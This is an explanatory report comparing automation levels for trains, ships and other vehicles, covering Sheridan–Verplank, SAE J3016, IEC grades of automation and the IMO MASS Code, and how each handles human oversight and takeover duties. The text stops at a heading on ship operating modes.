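# Automation levels in rail, shipping, aviation and drones: how they compare and whether one threshold for human oversight could serve all four

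## What automation levels measure

Automation levels are numbered steps that describe how people and machines divide the work of running a vehicle. At the lowest level a person does everything, at the highest a machine does, and at the levels between they share the work. Railways, shipping, aviation and the drone industry all have such scales, as does the car industry, whose scale is the best known. Engineers wrote most of them to discuss equipment with one another. Lawmakers have since used some of them to help decide when a person must be on board or watching.

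The label "highly automated" can cover very different arrangements, such as a metro train with no staff aboard and an airliner on autopilot. On the metro, computers start the train, drive it, stop it at the platform and work the doors, and the person in charge may be in a control centre several kilometres away. The airliner's autopilot can hold course, height and speed for hours, but two pilots stay on duty throughout and deal with whatever goes wrong. The metro is far more automated if the measure is how few people are at the controls, though the airliner probably ranks higher on the range of conditions its automation can handle.

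*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of air traffic control, usefully defines automation as a device or system that takes over, partly or wholly, a function that a person used to perform. A function is one task or group of tasks, such as keeping a lookout or closing doors. As the Council accepted, this definition means that what counts as automation changes over time. People no longer think of an automatic lift or a car's electric starter as automation, because the machine took over the job completely and they forgot that a person once did it.

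### Ten levels and four stages

Several of today's scales go back to research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control submersible vehicles, and the mechanical arms on them, from a distance. Their ten levels grade the ways in which an operator and a computer can share a decision. The National Research Council reprinted them in a version that Sheridan published in 1987, which runs roughly as follows:

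1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always reports what it did.
8. The computer acts, and reports only on request.
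9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether it reports.
10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

The middle levels matter most for human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, supervise it and step in. At level 5, the system acts only if a person agrees. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects. From level 7, the person hears about the action afterwards, if at all, and has no influence on it. According to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, condensed the ten levels into four categories, with divisions close to these points. Its "smart" category covers levels 2 to 5, "semi-autonomy" covers 6 and 7, and "autonomy" covers 8 to 10.

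No level on this scale is best for every task. The National Research Council thought most people would be happy with a washing machine at level 7 or higher but would want a babysitting robot at level 1 or 2. A vehicle can also move between levels, since pilots choose how much to hand over to automation depending on the manoeuvre.

The Council also drew on work by Sarter and Woods to separate two properties that the ladder combines, autonomy and authority. They use autonomy to mean a machine's capacity to carry on with little input once switched on, and authority to mean the power to do things that the operator cannot override. A system can have a narrow task and still have a high degree of authority. The Airbus A320 has software that keeps the aircraft inside its safe flight limits, and the crew can override it only by turning off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing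 777, pilots can exceed the equivalent limits without doing so.

Another weakness of a single scale is that it gives a whole job one level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four kinds of function that machines can take on, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

When another vessel crosses ahead of a cargo ship at night, radar and cameras detect it, which is acquisition. Working out its course and how close the two ships will pass is analysis. Choosing to turn to starboard is the decision, and moving the rudder is the action. On many ships machines already do most of the sensing and plotting, and an autopilot can steer the new course, but an officer chooses it. If a machine makes that choice too, only one of the four stages has changed and the equipment on the bridge may look the same, but the officer now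 checks decisions instead of making them. Parasuraman and colleagues warned of this kind of effect when they wrote that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can put new demands on the operator.

The National Academies show that Bureau Veritas, another body that certifies ships, built its scale on these four stages. At degree A2, the system gathers information, analyses it and initiates the action, but a person must confirm the decision. At A3 and A4, the system carries out all four stages. The person always learns of the system's decisions and actions at A3, but only in an emergency at A4. The four stages do not capture this difference, which matters for oversight.

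### The road scale

Other sectors borrow most visibly from the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International and better known as J3016. It has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to take over. At level 5 the stated conditions no longer apply, and the system can drive wherever and whenever an ordinary driver reasonably could.

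The most important division is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver has to notice trouble unprompted, which requires continuous supervision, in which a person watches the whole time and is ready to act. A level 3 user only has to be what SAE International calls "receptive". SAE illustrates this with a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having monitored the phone. This is on-call supervision, in which a person acts when an alert comes, although the level 3 user must also respond to obvious breakdowns, such as a burst tyre, whether or not there is an alert. After asking the user to take over, a level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. Whether that is long enough depends on the intervention time, the interval between an alert and the last moment at which a person can still prevent harm.

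Even specialists in transport safety misplace the point in the SAE levels where the human no longer has to supervise. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, compares automation at sea, in the air, on rail and on road. Its simplified table of the SAE levels has the human monitoring all the time at level 3, but SAE's own text does not require the level 3 user to supervise at all. So a lawmaker who borrows the number 3 for ships or trains may well make the same mistake.

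The road scale's idea of a fallback state recurs in every sector. This is a predefined, low-risk condition that a vehicle enters when it can no longer operate normally. SAE International calls it a "minimal risk condition" and defines it as stable and stopped, for example parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. At level 3 a person may have to bring the vehicle to that state, while at level 4 the system must be able to do so alone. Stopping works for cars and usually for trains, but an airliner cannot stop in flight, which is one reason the road definition cannot be applied word for word in every sector.

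An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions it is designed for, such as places, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A level means little without its ODD. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder technical job despite its lower level.

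That largely explains the metro, where trains can run without a driver partly because engineers made their surroundings so simple. According to Hoem and colleagues, in 2018 Rødseth proposed using the ODD for ships too. He and Fjørtoft then developed it into an "operational envelope", which also assigns each situation to the human operators or to the automation.

### Five measures under one number

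A level can stand for at least five different things, and most scales mix several of them.

The simplest thing automation levels measure is the share of tasks that machines perform. In the lower half of the road scale, the machine first controls steering or speed, then both, and then also watches the road.

Levels can also measure where the people are. In the scale that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, set out in 2018, the second and third degrees differ only in whether seafarers are on board. But location is a poor guide to the other things that levels measure. On the road scale, an empty vehicle can be at level 3 if a person elsewhere is ready to drive it remotely, while a car with someone asleep in the driver's seat can be at level 4. Bureau Veritas allows for ships with or without a crew at every degree above its lowest.

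Location also complicates the classification of remote operation, which is control of a vehicle, or of some of its functions, by a person who is not on board. The person has moved but may be doing exactly the same work as before. SAE International therefore states that remote driving "is not driving automation" and gives it no level of its own. By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made remote control the lowest of its four modes for unmanned systems, and the IMO put it in the middle of its scale. SAE also distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which the system still does the driving and a person only gives it information or advice. For example, an assistant might look through the vehicle's cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag.

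The third measure is how closely people watch the system, and the fourth is who handles failures. These are easy to confuse because they often change together. But a system can need no watching in normal running and still depend on a person when something breaks, as at Level 3 on the road scale.

Finally, there is capability, meaning how difficult a job the machine can do. SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name different divisions of roles and level 4 is not "better" than level 2. It rejects the idea that a higher level means a cleverer machine, which readers tend to assume.

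With the five measures apart, the metro and the airliner are easier to compare:

| Measure | Metro with no staff aboard | Airliner on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Machines drive and work the doors | Machines hold the flight path; pilots plan, talk to controllers and manage the systems |
| Where people are | In a control centre | In the cockpit |
| How closely they watch | Staff oversee the line and respond to alarms | Pilots supervise the flight throughout |
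| Who handles failure | The train can usually stop by itself; staff then recover it | The pilots take over |
| What the machine copes with | A closed track with few surprises | Weather, other traffic and long distances |

The metro comes out ahead on the first four rows and behind on the fifth. A single number for each vehicle would hide that.

### Who writes the scales, and what for

Automation scales have been written by standards bodies, including SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and by the IMO, a UN agency. Certification societies and industry associations have written further scales for ships, and the US military wrote its own for drones. Regulators also use scales. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard on human factors, sets out levels of automation alongside advice to designers,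 such as keeping users informed of what mode a system is in and what it is about to do.

Most of these scales began as descriptions. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, the road scale began as shared terminology for engineers and only later included the human roles in driving. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which it lists for revision. The foreword calls the text's use "entirely voluntary". The scales were also not meant to be borrowed between sectors. The National Academies reported that levels from other modes of transport do not transfer directly to ships because conditions at sea are so particular.

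Description and law were never fully separate, though. SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal", but it also says one of their purposes is to help lawmakers settle questions of scope. It took most of the levels from a 2013 report by the German Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation.

A threshold is the point on a scale at which a legal duty changes, for example the point at which nobody has to be on board or watching. Some US states have in effect set one on the road scale. SAE International notes that their laws define "autonomous" to mean roughly level 3 and above. There is a decent case for putting a threshold there, because the driver's duty to supervise ends at level 3. But a regulator who ties a duty to the level alone relies on the manufacturer's account of its own design, because the manufacturer normally assigns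 the level, and the level records what the designers intended. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the person ready to take over, and a level 4 test car with a safety driver at the wheel is still level 4. SAE International also holds that no complete set of tests could verify a system's level.

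## Trains: grades of automation 0 to 4

The railway scale has five grades of automation (GoA). At GoA0 a driver works by eye with almost no technical help, and at GoA4 a train runs with no staff on board. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, sets out the grades in two documents, both with the main title *Railway applications*. IEC 62290-1 (third edition, 2025) describes the systems that control urban trains, and IEC 62267 (2009) deals with the safety of trains that run without a driver or without any staff.

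The IEC defines a grade of automation by how staff and equipment share responsibility for a train's basic functions. Like the automation levels for road vehicles, the grade doesn't measure how sophisticated the equipment is.

A tram driver in street traffic usually works at GoA0, driving slowly enough to stop before reaching anything on the track. At GoA1 the driver still accelerates and brakes, but the signalling keeps trains apart and checks the driver's speed. At GoA2 equipment does the accelerating and braking, while the driver stays in the front cab, watches the track and stops the train if something is in the way. At GoA3 the staff on board neither drive nor watch the track. On London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs this way, an attendant looks after doors and passengers and can drive the train if the automation fails. GoA4 trains run without an attendant.

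People often call both GoA3 and GoA4 trains driverless. IEC keeps "driverless" for GoA3 and uses "unattended" for GoA4.

IEC 62267 divides the work of running a train into twelve functions, which the table condenses to six:

| Task | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Human | System | System | System | System |
| Setting the train in motion | Human | Human | Human starts it, system accelerates | System, sometimes after staff check that it is safe to leave | System |
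| Stopping the train in normal running | Human | Human | System | System | System |
| Watching for people and obstacles | Human | Human | Human | System | System |
| Closing the doors | Human | Human | Human | Human or system | System |
| Handling disruption | Human | Human | Human | Human on board | System, control-centre staff or both |

"Human" in the table means that staff are responsible for the task. IEC allows equipment to perform it, so a train with automatic doors can still be at GoA2.

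### Where supervision ends

Human oversight changes most between GoA2 and GoA3. A GoA2 driver supervises continuously, much like a driver at level 2 on the road scale. From GoA3 upwards, no person watches the track, so equipment has to detect obstacles or keep them off it.

GoA3 and GoA4 differ in whether staff are on board, which matters most when something goes wrong. If smoke fills a carriage in a tunnel, the attendant on a GoA3 train can walk through, see how bad it is, and lead people out. On a GoA4 train, a smoke detector or a passenger's emergency call has to raise the alarm, and control-centre staff may then look through the on-board cameras, speak to passengers over the loudspeakers and send help. IEC 62267 includes all of this equipment among its safeguards, along with rules for rescuing passengers.

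So a person can still be in charge of a GoA4 train. The IEC's wording is a little inconsistent, because it defines unattended operation as making the technical system responsible for every function, yet its table allows control-centre staff to handle emergencies, and it has separate requirements for their monitoring. In practice, one person in the control centre may be responsible for many trains, so supervision of any single train is mostly on-call.

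The meaning of "no staff" also varies. IEC 62290-1 counts anyone authorised to serve passengers directly as operations staff, so a host who cannot drive would seem to keep a train out of GoA4. Main-line railways use a narrower test. The ERTMS Users Group, an association of European railways, defines GoA4 in its *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) as having nobody on board competent to operate the train, so a train with only that host aboard would qualify. A law that set a threshold at GoA4 would need to specify which definition applies, because an operator could otherwise change the grade by changing the host's training.

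### What the line has to provide

The IEC defined the grades in IEC 62290-1, a standard for urban railways whose track is separate from road traffic and pedestrians. Trains on these lines continuously exchange data with the control system and report their position. The signalling permits each train to run up to a particular point and supervises its speed, so it handles much of a driver's safety work even before the driving is automated.

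Something also has to keep people off the track. IEC 62267 describes screens with doors along the platform edge, sensors that detect a person who has fallen from an open platform, fences and intrusion alarms along the line, and obstacle detectors on the train. None of these is compulsory. The railway authority carries out a risk analysis and agrees with the safety regulator which risks are tolerable and which need a safeguard. Two lines can therefore both be GoA4 and still have quite different protection.

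A level crossing does not automatically rule out running trains without a driver, because IEC 62267 contains requirements for crossings. But IEC removed level crossings from its list of normal track facilities in the 2025 edition of IEC 62290-1, which suggests that it sees less of a place for them on automated urban lines.

IEC 62290-1 starts at GoA1. A separate standard, *Railway applications* (IEC 63536), fills gaps at the lower end of the scale by covering trams that run by line of sight and a subdivision called GoA1a, for lines where the signalling checks the driver only intermittently.

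The Paris metro illustrates how much harder it is to replace drivers in watching for hazards than in controlling the train. By 1979 trains on 90% of the network drove themselves with staff on board, according to RATP Group's *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros*. Line 14, the first with no staff on its trains, opened in 1998, and RATP converted line 1 in 2012 and line 4 in 2023. Line 13 is still GoA2, with drivers handling the doors and safety functions, but Siemens is supplying the system that will take it to GoA4. New trains are due from 2027, nearly half a century after automatic driving became normal in Paris.

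### How many lines, and how safe

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), gives the best recent count. At the end of 2023 there were 2,279 km of GoA4 metro, or 11% of the world's total, and 60 cities had at least one such line, up from 13 in 2000. At the end of 2018 there were only 1,026 km, on 64 lines in 42 cities, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020). About two thirds of GoA4 length is now in the Asia-Pacific region.

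These totals are uncertain. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reported an estimate by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger of 1,686 km for 2023, about a quarter less than UITP's later figure for the same year. Different definitions could explain some of the gap. UITP's later count of metros includes some monorails and people movers but excludes suburban railways such as the Paris RER.

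A newer figure has a similar problem. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, the RATP subsidiary that runs railways abroad, puts the present network at more than 2,300 km, with roughly 1,000 km in China, which is probably too low. Since UITP's count, Riyadh has opened six automated lines totalling 176 km, which carried over 200 million passengers between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Railway Pro's *Study*. Adding these lines to UITP's count gives about 2,455 km.

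The evidence on safety is weaker. RATP Dev considers automated metros proven to be very safe, and credits continuous speed control and platform doors. Its study draws on more than thirty industry interviews and the group's own expertise. These experts know the systems well, but many of them also sell or run them, and their confidence cannot replace accident rates as evidence.

Even good accident rates would be hard to interpret, because driverless lines tend to be newer and many have platform doors, which would also protect passengers on a line with drivers. A fair comparison would match lines by age, crowding and platform protection, then count injuries per passenger journey.

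Individual accidents do show where the weak points are. In June 2019 an unattended train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators found that a broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, a failure the designers had not guarded against. In May 2021 an automated train full of passengers in Kuala Lumpur collided with an empty one that a member of staff was driving manually, injuring more than 200 people. Two accidents cannot establish a rate, but nobody could have identified the wiring weakness or the risk of returning to manual driving from the line's grade alone.

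### Automatic driving on main lines

IEC 62267 normally excludes intercity and main-line services, but Europe's main-line railways have adopted the grades too. They have built automatic train operation (ATO) on top of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the common signalling system that limits how far and how fast each train may go.

Under EUG's requirements, trackside equipment sends the train a "journey profile", which contains its stopping points and times, and "segment profiles", which describe the line ahead. The onboard ATO equipment calculates the most energy-efficient way to keep to the timetable within the limits ETCS allows, then controls the motors and brakes. If ATO makes a mistake, ETCS should still prevent the train from going too fast or too far, so EUG does not class ATO as safety-critical.

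ETCS protects a train from other trains and from excessive speed, but it cannot detect a fallen tree. At GoA2 the driver still checks that the track is clear, starts the automatic driving, and takes over when something goes wrong. EUG requires ATO to disengage at GoA1 and GoA2 if the line does not match the data ATO has received. EUG does not require this at GoA3 or GoA4, presumably because there may be no driver to take over.

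European agreement also extends only to GoA2. EUG describes its requirements for GoA1 and GoA2 as commonly agreed, and includes those for GoA3 and GoA4 only for information. The European Union's Technical Specifications for Interoperability, which set common rules so that trains can cross borders, define automatic operation at GoA2. *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, uses those specifications for trains in passenger service, with a driver supervising. Its design for empty trains moving between a depot and a station is GoA4.

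That combination makes sense, since an empty, slow-moving train poses fewer risks to people. Hamburg demonstrated a similar arrangement in 2021, when suburban trains ran automatically with a driver aboard and then turned round at the end of the line without one. Thameslink trains in central London have used ATO over ETCS in passenger service since 2018, always with a driver in the cab.

### Why open lines are harder

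Metro operators can keep most obstacles off the track, but a main line may run for hundreds of kilometres past fields, footpaths and roads. Fencing all of it as tightly as a metro would be very expensive, so a driverless train there has to detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) examines this problem for a proposed GoA4 system in Berlin that would use cameras on the front of the train. Its main concern is how to measure success, because developers of machine-learning systems usually report average performance, and a detector with an excellent average can still fail consistently in one rare situation. For example, a hypothetical camera system that spots 99.9% of obstacles might miss nearly every person in dark clothing at a tunnel mouth, which a railway would need to know before removing the driver.

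Hunter and colleagues propose a seven-step method that starts by describing the line and its hazards. Later steps use past incident reports and interviews with drivers, and set out how the train should respond to each hazard. The last step states the conditions in which the train can run safely. Siemens Mobility supported the work, which concerns a system that does not yet exist. The method is a plan for gathering evidence and cannot show that camera detection is good enough.

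Level crossings also allow people onto the track. A driver who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing can sound the horn, brake and call the signaller. Drivers also report damaged track, pass failed signals at low speed under instruction, and inspect the train after a strange noise. Railway rulebooks generally assign these jobs to someone in the cab. Automating the driving means reassigning all of them, which on an international route would require changing more than one country's rules.

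Progress has been slower than suppliers hoped. Alstom's *Autonomous mobility* set a goal of fully automated regional and freight prototypes by 2023, with wider use beginning in 2025, and said that regulation had not kept up with technology. Europe's Rail's *R2DATO presentation video for UITP stand TRA 2026* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for GoA4 that railways can adopt at scale, with the first demonstrators and supporting technologies dating from 2025. Regulation probably explains some of the delay, but removing every legal barrier would not solve the obstacle-detection problem.

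### The Pilbara and the American crew rule

The best-known exception is Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system, which has run driverless iron ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018. The trains are about 2.4 km long and travel hundreds of kilometres between the company's mines and ports, while staff monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. AutoHaul shows that GoA4 can work outside a metro, for heavy freight on open track with level crossings.

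Rio Tinto's driverless trains in the Pilbara are weaker evidence for railways elsewhere. The company controls the mines, track, trains and ports, and it carries ore through a very thinly populated region, with no passengers to rescue if a train stops. A national railway has many operators and far more people near its tracks. The Pilbara trains have also had at least one accident, in May 2024, when one ran into stationary wagons.

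In April 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule based on crew size rather than grade of automation. It generally requires at least two crew members on a train, with exceptions and a process for approving some one-person operations. Freight railways challenged it in court. Under the rule as issued, a railway that installed excellent automatic driving would not automatically be allowed to remove a crew member. This protects against optimistic claims about equipment, but it also gives railways less reason to install equipment that might prevent accidents.

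### What the grades leave out

Remote driving has no obvious place on the scale. IEC 62267 puts the driver in the front cab at both GoA1 and GoA2, so a train driven from an office over a video link fits neither grade. It does not fit GoA4 either, because a person is driving. Yet a control centre might well want to move a broken-down GoA4 train this way. The train would then depend on one person's attention and a radio link, although the line would still officially be GoA4.

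A grade also describes a train and a line together. EUG requires that a train can always run at the highest grade that both its equipment and the trackside equipment support, so the grade can change during a journey. The grades don't have to build on one another, so a railway can equip a train for GoA4 without making it capable of GoA2. EUG's requirements also allow automatic and ordinary trains to share a line, and a duty tied to the grade could then apply to one train and not to the next.

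The top of the scale is particularly coarse. A shuttle in a sealed tunnel and an ore train crossing open country are both at GoA4, though the ore train has to handle far more situations. Hunter and colleagues describe a Chinese classification, "fully autonomous operation", that is meant to address this by dividing the range covered by GoA3 and GoA4 into three categories. It uses the idea of a driving task from SAE International's road scale, which is the moment-to-moment decisions involved in operating a vehicle, and relates the train's ability to perform that task to an operational design domain.

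In this classification, "autonomous" therefore describes what the train can do and under which conditions, whereas a GoA4 rating mainly establishes that no staff are on board. The classification is more useful to a regulator deciding whether equipment that works in a tunnel can be trusted on an open line. It also requires much more evidence, because an inspector can see whether a train has an attendant but not whether the train would recognise a person on the track at night.

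## Ships: from four degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

Shipping has moved further from automation levels than rail has. Between 2018 and 2021, the IMO sorted automated ships into four "degrees of autonomy" while it reviewed whether its treaties could apply to them. In May 2026, it adopted a safety code for these ships that has no such degrees. Instead, a company seeking approval under the code states whether a person or software performs each function in each part of the voyage, and who supervises.

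### The four degrees

The IMO's degrees were:

1. Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board run it. Some operations may be automatic and at times unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
2. Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, who can take over from the people ashore.
3. Degree three is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board.
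4. Degree four is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The IMO did not intend the four degrees as a ranking, though people often read them as one. In the framework for its review, whose results it published in the circular MSC.1/Circ.1638, it stated that the list "does not represent a hierarchical order" and that a ship could operate at more than one degree on a single voyage.

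The list's odd shape comes from the purpose of the review, which was to check, for each degree, whether each treaty provision would stop such a ship from operating, needed clarifying, or caused no difficulty. The treaties were generally written for ships with a crew, so it mattered a great deal whether anyone was on board. For example, a rule that an officer must inspect the lifeboats can be followed at degree two, but at degree three there is no officer on board to do it.

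As a description of automation, though, the degrees mix up where the people are and who makes the decisions. Separating the two gives a grid that the degrees fill unevenly:

| Who decides | People on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| People on board, with help from machines | Degree one | Not possible |
| People ashore | Degree two | Degree three |
| The ship's own software | Degree four, or degree one if seafarers stand ready to take control | Degree four |

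A ship that navigates by itself while a crew looks after the engines could therefore be at degree one or degree four. Degrees two and three have a different gap, because they don't specify how much of the work the software does. One remote operator might steer an uncrewed ship by joystick over a video link, while another enters routes for six uncrewed ships and monitors them as they follow those routes by themselves. All seven ships could be at degree three, although the two operators do very different jobs.

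These gaps led states to make their own assumptions during the review about what the degrees meant, according to *Comments on documents* (2021), a submission to the IMO by IACS, the international association of the societies that certify ships. One proposal was to focus on functions and tasks. The review also left open basic questions, such as what "master" and "crew" mean on a ship with nobody aboard and whether a remote operator is a seafarer.

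Even so, the IMO at first expected to keep the degrees. When it finished the review in 2021, it foresaw a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". According to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note from the shipowners' insurer West P&I, the degrees were never mandatory, and the IMO did not intend them to classify conventional ships in service.

### What the MASS Code has instead

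The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It is non-mandatory, so its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". It applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, but not to passenger ferries, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

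A ship comes under the Code as a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. Its flag state, the country where it is registered, must also judge that complying with the ordinary rules would be impracticable or insufficient. No level of automation is enough by itself, and the preamble rules out treating a ship as a MASS just because it is more automated than usual. The threshold is therefore an official's judgement about a particular ship, and two flag states could reasonably judge the same ship differently.

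The Code does not use the four degrees, although some press reports say it does. They do not appear in its definitions, chapters, certificate forms or annexes. The only trace is in the definition of a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". The mistake is understandable, given what the IMO had announced in 2021. In addition, the adopted text is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), which is dated 3 July, and at least one early commentator had to work from a draft.

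The old terms have persisted in the industry too. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, an article for the trade association Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) objected that people were still using the degrees to explain autonomous ships a month after the Code's adoption. She pointed out that one function on a ship can be autonomous while another is remotely operated and a third needs people on board. This arrangement can also change with traffic, weather or the quality of the radio link, she noted.

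The Code reserves the word "autonomous" for processes and equipment. Under paragraph 4.2, these are autonomous if they are "designed and verified" to determine control actions under specified conditions without human intervention. A control action can be any of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, from acquiring information to acting on it. The requirement for verification differs from the road scale, where a level only records what the designers intended. However, the IMO's press release, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), applied "autonomous" to whole ships again.

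Paragraph 4.22 defines modes of operation as the conditions under which a ship's functions run: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. The two things that the degrees mixed up are now separate. Under paragraph 8.6, the description of each mode should identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- which "agent", a person or a piece of software, has each function
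- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents
- where the agents are
- which other systems and staff take part

A supervising agent can also be software, so the IMO allows one program to check another if people can still step in.

A single degree of autonomy for a ship, or even for its navigation, would hide differences in what the system can do without approval. An autonomous navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change the plan until the master has approved it. That is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where the computer acts once a person agrees. The same system can apparently turn to avoid another ship without the master's approval, though it should alert the master if circumstances force it off the plan, which is closer to level 7.

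### Certificates

The flag state, or a body acting for it, issues the ship a MASS Safety Certificate with a record attached. The model record has a table for each phase of the voyage, showing who or what performs each function in each mode, who or what supervises it, and where they are. It also lists the ship's limits and what the ship does when it exceeds them.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Both the ship and the centre need a document setting the minimum number of qualified staff, and a centre that operates several ships needs a plan for sharing out the watches. If a centre approved to control one ship wants to add a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. This review is sensible because the operator would have less attention to give the first ship, even though its equipment would be unchanged.

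Approval runs from preliminary design through testing to operation. Companies can use simulation for some tests, but it cannot replace full-scale trials. A ship can start work under a provisional certificate while testing continues, but only in the area and for the period that the flag state specifies.

An inspector would learn far more from the record than from "degree three". But records are much harder to compare between ships, and an inspector in a foreign port would need some expertise to judge whether the division of work makes sense.

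### Who has to be able to take over

Paragraph 8.7, on human oversight, begins by stating that the crew and remote operators responsible for running the ship should be able to understand the information its systems provide, supervise those systems, verify their decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if necessary.

Paragraph 8.7.2 adds that these people should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task, because the IMO considers that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. This duty applies however good the software is. The Code has no equivalent of level 4 on the road scale, at which nobody has to be ready to take over the car.

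Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master is legally responsible for the ship in every mode and should have the means to intervene. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

Under the Code, the master should be on board if anyone else is. This is probably the closest the Code comes to a threshold, and it depends on where people are. A ship with the best navigation software would still need its master aboard if an engine technician were travelling on it.

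The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may be responsible for. In an emergency, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master could hardly do that for two ships at once, so when flag states approve crewing plans, they will need to decide how many ships one master may be responsible for.

Under paragraph 8.7.4, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume control. The IMO sets no minimum time, which is reasonable because the time available to intervene varies so much. A ship in mid-ocean may detect another vessel at least half an hour before they would meet, while in a harbour the margin can be a minute or two. Other provisions help protect that time. Alerts should sound both when a critical system is about to leave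 the conditions it was designed for and when it has left them, and the navigation override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

The IMO does not settle whether a person has to watch continuously. It calls for an "appropriate and effective watch", which remote operators may keep from shore. Since software can supervise functions, a company could make a case for on-call supervision on quiet stretches of ocean. The international collision regulations are a bigger obstacle, because they require every ship to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times, and the Code leaves them in force. The Code does not state that cameras and microphones satisfy that rule, though lawyers can argue that they do.

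### Friedman's objection

Friedman (2026), a scholar of the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that these duties seem to contradict the Code's definition of autonomy. She worked from an advanced draft of the Code. She doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice if it is meant to run without human intervention, yet people must oversee it and be prepared to take it over. In her view, the drafters acknowledged the contradiction in paragraph 8.7.2 but did not resolve it, and the requirement for a minimum crew makes the problem worse.

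She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without people, with systems on the ship and ashore communicating with each other. An unstaffed centre would mean that the human element was no longer at the core of maritime operations, as the IMO says it is, but a ship whose centre needs people might not count as autonomous.

Paragraph 4.2 of the Code covers what equipment can do under specified conditions, while paragraph 8.7 covers what people must be able to do. This wording suggests that software could meet the definition by taking a ship across the Atlantic without anyone touching the controls, even if an officer could have overridden it at any moment.

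The adopted text also helps with her other points. A ship's crewing document can assign each post to someone on board or to a remote operator, so the minimum crew doesn't have to be on the ship. Software in the centres ashore can be an agent, but the IMO defines a remote operator as a qualified person, and the master must be human.

The answer does not work for voyage planning. The IMO lists voyage planning among the functions that can be autonomous, but the master has to approve every plan before the system uses it. Friedman is therefore right about this function at least, because a person intervenes every time.

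The word "always" in paragraph 8.7.2 is also a problem. When a ship with no one aboard loses its radio link, nobody can take over. The IMO clearly expects this, because it requires machinery to tolerate a lost connection. A mandatory version could require operators to be ready to take over whenever the link is working, and state that the ship must operate without them when it is not.

Friedman does see one legal advantage in keeping people in charge. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as caused by humans, so a spill that software alone caused might not count as pollution. That would be harder to argue if a human master were responsible at all times.

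### One voyage in several modes

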